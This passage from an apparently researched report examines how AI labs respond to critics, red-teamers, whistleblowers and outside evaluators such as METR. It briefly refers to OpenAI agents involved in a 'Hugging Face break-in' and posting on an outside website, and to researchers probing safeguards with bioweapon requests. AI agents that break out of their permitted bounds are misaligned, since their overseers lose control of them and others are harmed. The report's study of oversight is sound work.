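Many replies were about Coxon himself. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", in a post reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). The Daily Wire called Coxon an entry-level employee without an impressive technical background and said he had been at Anthropic for five months at most. The blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), put it at four months but also wrote that Coxon had joined in July, which would make it about two.

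Whichever figure is right, Coxon had not been at Anthropic for long. His first post mentioned three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which a reader could easily take to mean a longer stay. But Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o. Even *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), a hostile essay by a veteran AI researcher, describes him as "the real thing technically" and mentions his silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

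Other critics thought someone had organised the resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, which paddo regarded as an ordinary press embargo, an arrangement that lets journalists prepare a story in advance. The Daily Wire suggested that Anthropic might have "deployed" Coxon to bring about regulation that would hold back its competitors. Goertzel did not doubt that Coxon's fear was sincere, but thought he had believed in AI doom before joining either lab and that effective altruists had helped him choose the timing.

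The theory about Anthropic is the less plausible of the two. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October and at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. It would have taken a great risk by arranging for its own employee to call it irresponsible and propose a ban on its work. Coxon told Axios that he could not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value because he left before any of his shares vested. The Daily Wire fairly asked whether he still held shares in OpenAI.

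A later report gave the other theory some support. Coxon had denied on Fox News that he coordinated his resignation with any third party. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, then reported, citing unnamed sources, that his interviews had been booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent AI safety figures. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the report's summary to the forum Free Republic. DEY. could have booked the interviews even if Coxon had decided to resign on his own, but one source also said that the firm had arranged for another safety advocate to appear at the same time. That would mean DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand, which would make Coxon's denial at least misleading.

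None of the critics named here spoke for a lab, and there is no public evidence that a lab paid for or encouraged their attacks. A remark calling the posts "outlandish" was attributed to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, but paddo could not trace it to a source. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

Anthropic did not attack Coxon in public either. It gave Huamani no immediate response and later told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Several of its researchers supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree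 with him."

paddo considered this agreement cheap, because Amodei accepted the danger but not the remedy. In an essay the day before, Amodei had written that slowing down did not mean halting the training of models. That is a real disagreement with Coxon, but Amodei expressed it as an argument about policy and left Coxon's age and experience out of it.

### Power: Helen Toner and Alex Bores

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she and two colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. The paper said ChatGPT's release had pushed other companies to hurry, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude.

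According to the New York Times, Sam Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper, and that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He thought any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Altman then tried to get her off the board, and she later said he had lied to other directors to do it. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he admitted handling the attempt clumsily but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him that November for not being consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

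Altman reportedly complained about Toner's position as a director and the harm to the company, not about the paper's accuracy. That would be reasonable at most companies, where directors are expected to be loyal and can raise their concerns in private. But OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose declared duty was to humanity, and a director could reasonably think this duty included publishing honest research on the race between labs. Altman could also have answered the paper by explaining why releasing ChatGPT was responsible.

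Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, faced much better-funded opposition when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future named him as its first target. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, and its largest donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally with his wife, Anna.

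Leading the Future said openly that it opposed Bores because, in its view, state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China. Bores replied that he was glad the group was being so straightforward and that he would pass its message on to voters. But the group's advertising focused on his former job at the data company Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use for deportations. Bores said he had left Palantir in 2019 because of that work. One of Leading the Future's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

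Money from the AI industry also supported Bores. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation, and an allied super PAC began buying advertisements for him. Some Anthropic staff gave their own money to Public First. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of coverage by 13 outlets, found that the outlets disagreed on whether there were four or five donors and whether they gave a total of $1.26 million or $2.2 million.

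Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Six days later, Everything-PR's *AI PACs Have a Comms Problem* (2026) put spending by AI groups in one congressional primary at more than $23 million. This figure almost certainly refers to Bores's race and seems to combine spending by both sides. The money may not have decided the result, because Bores faced a crowded field that included a grandson of President Kennedy and a former aide to the retiring congressman.

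Opposing a legislator because of a law he wrote is a normal part of politics, and Bores was seeking more power over the companies that wanted him to lose. The advertisements are easier to criticise than the decision to oppose him, since they told voters little about the law that had prompted them. Anthropic's donation suggests that the industry isn't united against its critics. It also supports the accusation about funding, because a group that takes millions from Anthropic can't fairly present itself as independent of it.

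### When is it fair to question a critic's credibility?

Four questions help to separate a fair challenge from a smear:

- Is it true? A shared donor is a fact that anyone can check, but "controlled by" a donor is a further claim that needs its own evidence.
- Is it relevant to what the critic said? As with Ines's shares in a competitor, a conflict of interest matters much less once the critic has produced evidence that others can check.
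- Does the challenger apply the same standard to both sides? Someone who discounts a safety group because of its donors should also discount a think tank that AI investors pay for.
- Does the challenger answer the substance as well? A journalist may have good reason to report a conflict of interest and stop there. A lab usually knows whether the criticism is correct and can say so.

OpenAI's complaint about the NBC article does well on the first two. Tarbell paid the reporter, and one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute, was a subject of the story. That gave readers a reason to check whether the article treated the institute too kindly. It gave them much less reason to doubt that OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, which the company admitted, or that the subpoenas were broad, since OpenAI's strategy chief published the requests to Encode.

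OpenAI's record on the third question is poor. In early 2026, organisers of an OpenAI-backed child-safety campaign approached advocacy groups without mentioning the company's involvement, the San Francisco Standard reported. OpenAI was the sole funder of the coalition that grew out of the campaign and had pledged $10 million to it. At least two groups withdrew when they learned of the financial ties. OpenAI had already defended the subpoenas in public, but its complaint to NBC was about something else. NBC was right to add the disclosure, which did not weaken the evidence for the story's main findings.

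Dismissing Coxon as a junior employee with a short tenure is a weaker attack. He had spent only months at Anthropic, but he was not new to the field. His short stay would matter if he had claimed to know of a hidden incident or a decision by senior managers. His main claim was that people at the labs fear what they are building, and several of them confirmed it under their own names. Lichtenberg also points out that more senior people had given similar warnings since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the risks. Their agreement does not prove that the danger is as great as they think, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

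The Daily Wire discounted Coxon because he was junior, then treated the support of Hubinger, who leads a team, as a sign that Anthropic was using panic to win regulation. Seniority therefore does not seem to have been the real standard either, since this reasoning would discount a warning from any employee.

The same article also objected to what Coxon said. It argued that nobody had explained how an AI could get from hacking a website to killing everyone, and that the most dangerous infrastructure, such as the control systems of nuclear power plants, is physically cut off from the internet. Coxon's supporters would need to answer this objection however long he had worked at Anthropic.

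## What can a lab do to outside researchers who test its models?

A lab will struggle to discredit a critic whose test results others can repeat, but outsiders usually need the lab's permission to get those results. The lab can suspend the accounts of researchers who test without permission, or threaten to sue them. It also decides what third-party evaluators see and for how long, what they may publish, and whether they can come back.

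### Suspended accounts

Suppose a university researcher wants to repeat the test that Ines's colleagues cut short. She has to ask the lab's released model for help with a biological weapon and see whether it refuses. Her messages will look much like an attacker's, and the lab's terms of service forbid both kinds of request.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. It found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in their models, such as finding prompts that get past safeguards. Few companies explained how they enforced these rules, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

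The team knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were fair. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of scenes from well-known films. According to the paper, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. The company gave no refunds, so suspensions could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts harder to open.

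Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause covers infringement, not criticism, but Southen couldn't show that the product copied films without making it do so. We would need to know how Midjourney treated ordinary users who made the same pictures but didn't publicize them to tell whether it was enforcing a rule or punishing a critic.

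Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was emailing similar warnings to users who probed the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model, threatening to withdraw their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, which pay people to find flaws. He said the warning hindered his safety research. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop such probing, since competitors could learn from the reasoning.

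Researchers can avoid suspension by testing models whose weights they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues reported that Meta's Llama models were popular with safety researchers partly for this reason. But a flaw in Llama may not exist in a closed model that far more people use.

### The threat of a lawsuit

Two American laws might let a lab sue a researcher who gets past its safeguards. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who break technical locks on copyrighted works. Neither fits model testing neatly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a computer system does not violate the CFAA merely by using it for an improper purpose. Breaching a lab's terms of service is therefore probably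 not enough on its own to violate the CFAA.

No AI lab appears to have sued a safety researcher under either law. The nearest example in Longpre and colleagues' paper is OpenAI accusing the New York Times of hacking its products, after the newspaper sued it over copyright. The newspaper was collecting evidence for its own case, so OpenAI might treat an academic differently. Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 anyway, and the US government refused in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account rules. Those rules are also easier for a lab to use against a researcher, since it can suspend an account without going to court.

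### What invited evaluators agree to

METR, the nonprofit that later examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, often tests models around the time of their release. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. METR (2026) wrote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for secrets, and that the review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

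An earlier review also seems to have been mild. Sato, who worked on METR's report on GPT-5, said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions. In these examples, OpenAI used its power lightly when the findings were fairly reassuring. The informal understanding would matter much more if an evaluator found something that could delay a release.

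### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms METR and OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 for investigating the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher were to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

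OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from the last week of that period. The team could answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

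METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed thirty extracts from the models' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated on the first page that the report noted any other removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied computing credits worth about $400,000.

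Nolan reported that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week, and asked whether the company had refused any requests. METR itself gave a more favorable account, writing that OpenAI's staff answered questions readily and that the company supplied more data when the first batch proved inadequate. OpenAI was also still investigating the incident and had secrets about an unreleased model to protect.

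The limits still affected what the public learned. METR's agreement had ruled out the question of a wider pattern, which researchers without any agreement later helped to answer. According to Blumenthal's letter, they found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They could do this only because the agents had left evidence on the public internet. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

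### The promise of "employee-like" access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whatever its competitors did. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow, NPR reported. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that they should give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

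Anthropic gave a METR team inside access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it is also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic promised not to veto their reports. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

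OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, also with restricted access. The table compares these two pilots with METR's work at each company.

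| Evaluator and lab | Time and people | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people, six days | Records from set dates, for seven agreed questions | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Redactions only in preset categories |
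| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

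OpenAI's pilots are a large improvement on the summer's investigation, in which three people worked for six days. That is 18 days of work, whereas Apollo's six people could put in about 500 over four months. But critics told NPR that the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak called Altman's September post an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had dismissed him weeks earlier, by his account over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied to the criticism that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

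The rules on talking to staff could matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from having a junior employee's guess published as fact, and Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an engineer like Ines, who wants to tell an evaluator about a shortened test, might first have to let her employer know she is talking.

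### How dependence can soften criticism

An evaluator may soften a report without the lab asking or threatening it, because it knows the lab can choose someone else next time. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to one company's models loses a large part of its work. Even an evaluator with no concern for its own future might worry that a harsh report would lead every lab to stop inviting outsiders.

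METR described this second worry in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outside investigators, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, although in June it had made no such changes in response to the company's review. METR stands by its substantive claims. Some of the edits may simply have made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell without the earlier drafts.

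This admission is direct evidence that dependence influenced a report's wording, but not that METR hid a finding. The August report was damaging enough for Blumenthal to cite it against OpenAI. In November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reported that it led to calls for new regulation. METR probably wouldn't have published either report if it were intent on pleasing the labs.

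Dependence can also affect who gets access. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without contacts might never hear back. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the embedded work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that such ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's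 authority whenever it likes. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part, since it can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

Mowshowitz cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thought Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, looked much like contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI, but the public should not expect the same kind of scrutiny from Goodfire as from an investigator.

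The newer agreements partly address the problem by letting evaluators describe the limits on their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights make it harder for a lab to hide a restriction, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism of one.

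### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue anyone who followed its published rules for research. Those rules would require researchers to avoid other people's private data, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts for good-faith research. It would also offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

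Companies worry that bad actors would claim the same protection. A person caught collecting weapons advice could say it was for a study. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on how people behaved rather than what they called themselves. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who sold the method, would have broken the rules and could still face a lawsuit.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can review everything a person did, but a company may have to decide within minutes whether to stop someone who is extracting dangerous instructions. Suspending a researcher by mistake does little harm if the account is restored later, but the company can't take back dangerous instructions once someone has them. So a company may reasonably suspend an account first, as long as it then investigates.

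The proposal could avoid some of these mistakes by having universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their accounts. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Advance approval would help the university researcher in the invented case more than it would help an independent artist like Southen. It would also fail if companies accepted only a few friendly institutions, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged.

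*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up paper by Longpre and a larger group, dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports on more than security bugs and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for distributing reports. The shared system matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Without it, a researcher has to contact each company separately, and one company's promise not to sue does not bind the others.

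Some labs had adopted parts of this by 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran bug bounties, and several labs had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and generally did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or dangerous advice. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company could decide whether its own promise protected a researcher who criticised it. OpenAI went furthest by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although the wording left it unclear who and what qualified. Such protections were still not standard in mid-2025, when California's expert report on frontier AI found that companies' terms often prohibited safety research.

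Even a generous safe harbour covers only the company's own legal claims. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even to test a model. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that policy was written for research into security flaws and may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A safe harbour also does not oblige a lab to give anyone access to an unreleased model, so evaluators such as METR would still need an invitation.

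## How common is retaliation, and does it silence people?

Nobody knows what share of people who criticise AI labs face retaliation. Calculating that share would require knowing how many people raised concerns and how many of them the labs punished. Journalists have uncovered some punishments, but many concerns never leave the company, and labs don't generally publish how many they receive. Any estimate has to start from other industries, where researchers have tried to measure the rate.

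### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker designed their March 2026 study with AI regulation in mind. They drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews, news reports and academic work, then filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the aftermath.

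Most results are given as ranges because the sources often left a question open. For example, fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in 13 cases and did not in 5, while 12 were unclear. The share is therefore between 43% (13 of 30), if fear was absent from all the unclear cases, and 83% (25 of 30), if it was present in all of them. The sources were clearer about retaliation itself, which between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered (57% to 67%).

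| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Likely error if applied to whistleblowers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Probably too high |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% | Probably too high |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% | Probably too high |
| Received death threats | 13–23% | Too high |
| Reported anonymously | 13% | Too low |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% | Too low for everyone who sees wrongdoing |

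The ranges account for missing information but not for chance variation, which is large in a sample of 30. Even if exactly 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 73%, and it would apply only to the kind of case that gets onto such lists.

Drawing the sample from a list of notable whistleblowers pushes the retaliation figure up. An engineer who tells her manager about a problem, sees it fixed and keeps her job will never appear on the list, but she might if the company fires her and she sues. Everyone in the sample also got their information out, so it leaves out people who gave up because their employers frightened or discredited them, which pushes the figure down. The first effect is probably larger, since most workplace complaints are minor and end quietly, but nobody has measured either one.

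The career figures have the same problem, because a sample of famous whistleblowers probably exaggerates both the losses and the gains. Between 17% and 30% of the whistleblowers ended up better off, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of her case, an outcome few ordinary whistleblowers can expect. Publicity also attracts death threats. Of the four people known to have received them, three worked for private companies and one was a United Nations official whose case involved the Sudanese government.

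Beri and Baker accept that their figure for anonymity is too low because a named person makes a better news story. AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI insiders, has collected 22 cases from AI and big tech companies. The insider stayed anonymous in 16 of them, or 73%, compared with 13% in the older sample. AIWI deliberately looked for anonymous sources in news reports, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but it would be a mistake to assume that AI whistleblowers usually give their names.

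The bias in the last row matters most for judging whether retaliation silences people. The sample includes only people who eventually spoke up, so it misses anyone who stayed silent out of fear. Among all people who discover wrongdoing, the share who are afraid is therefore likely to be higher than in the sample.

AI labs may also differ from these employers. Most of the organisations had more than 10,000 staff, 43% of the cases came from government, and the most common industry was intelligence. A dismissed AI researcher may find another job more easily than a dismissed intelligence officer. But Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, so a reputation for disloyalty could spread quickly.

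### Larger studies of retaliation

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and asked who had brought each one to light. Starting from frauds instead of whistleblowers avoided part of the bias toward famous whistleblowers. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

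That figure is higher than Beri and Baker's, but it rests on few people, because employees exposed only about a sixth of the 216 frauds. It also leaves out employees who stayed anonymous, who were presumably harder to punish. It best describes the risk to someone who publicly exposes a major fraud.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of corporate ethics officers, surveys ordinary workers. In its 2020 survey, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Respondents judged for themselves what had happened and why, and many of the harms were milder than dismissal. It is hard to believe that changes in employers' behavior explain the whole 35-point rise in three years, so some of it probably reflects who answered and what they counted as retaliation.

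In the same surveys, the share of employees who reported the misconduct they saw also rose over those three years, from 69% to 86%. Retaliation may still have deterred some employees from reporting.

Together, these studies make it likely that an insider who exposes serious wrongdoing at a lab runs a large risk of some retaliation, but they don't support a percentage estimate. They provide almost no evidence about evaluators and external critics.

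### What surveys of AI workers have found

In an October 2026 poll by the Movchan Agency, 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

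The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "AI workers" can include many people who have never worked at a lab. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let a colleague's inflated sales claim pass would count. A person who says nothing in a meeting may also write to her manager about the concern later. However, the answers about equity are consistent with the exit terms OpenAI used until May 2024.

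An earlier AIWI survey covered employees of frontier labs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with the group's founder, most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Such employees might stay silent even at a company that had never punished anyone. In Beri and Baker's cases too, doubt that anyone would act on a report deterred people about as often as fear of retaliation did.

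AIWI is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University about barriers to speaking up, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI has promised to publish a report. Such research is awkward because the steps that reassure respondents and the steps that keep out impostors undermine each other. To reassure respondents, AIWI makes every question optional, including the name of their employer, and promises not to collect metadata. To keep out impostors, it asks trivia that only lab staff should know, and says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form.

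### How to measure silence

In a better survey, people would first say whether they had seen something that worried them, then whether they had told anyone and, if not, why. Otherwise the results don't distinguish people who kept quiet out of fear from people who had nothing to report.

Researchers can also use a list experiment, which makes it impossible to tell how any one person answered. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked past midnight this month". The other sees the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% of staff have kept quiet out of fear. The method needs hundreds of respondents to give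 a usable answer, which would be hard to get at a small lab but possible across several large ones.

Researchers can also compare what people do before and after a frightening event. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in June 2013. OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 would allow a similar comparison. If safety reports by its staff fell that autumn while reports at other labs held steady, fear would be a plausible explanation, but a company that had just fixed its worst problems would also receive fewer reports.

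An investigator can avoid that difficulty by starting from a problem that certainly existed, such as the poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees reportedly warned about before the Hugging Face break-in. The investigator could then find out who else had noticed it and ask each of them what they did. This would identify people like Pavel, Ines's colleague who kept quiet.

### Testimony of fear

So far, the evidence for a chilling effect at the labs is mostly people's claims that one exists. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed warned that their firing was frightening former colleagues. According to NPR, Jasmine Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

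Wang and the others were in touch with former colleagues, so they may well have heard such fears directly. But they were also in a dispute with the company and had an interest in showing that it had done wider damage. Colleagues who became more careful with confidential documents, but no more hesitant to raise safety concerns, would be responding as OpenAI presumably wanted.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) make a similar argument in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* about Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive who had opposed "adult mode". They write that almost no one can prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still inside. That is a reasonable prediction of how staff would react, but the three campaign for stronger laws (Koch founded AIWI) and don't report any staff reacting that way.

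Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind employees in London have complained of a legally binding censorship regime. The complaint is evidence of a restriction, but because someone told the press, it also shows that the restriction does not silence everyone.

### The July 2026 letter

The largest sign that lab staff still speak out is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter released on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The public list, as copied that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at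 Meta. By the next day there were 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Signing the letter mostly did not mean defying an employer, which makes the number of names less remarkable. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore shows that staff will publicly call AI dangerous when their bosses agree, but it is poor evidence of whether they would report a manager for cutting a test short.

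Even so, 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously. Google staff made up about a sixth of all signatories but roughly a quarter of the anonymous ones. thezvi names only OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsers, so Google's employees may have been less sure that their company approved. They may also have had other reasons, such as stricter rules on speaking in public.

Anonymity was more common when staff put pressure on their own employers. Earlier in 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged both companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget reported that only about half gave their names. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn withheld their names. This is what one would expect if people judge the risk of each statement separately,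 though those who signed the Pentagon letter were also opposing the government.

Some people took more risk than the July letter required. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, added a signed comment that began "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". The list also gives some idea of what happened to earlier critics:

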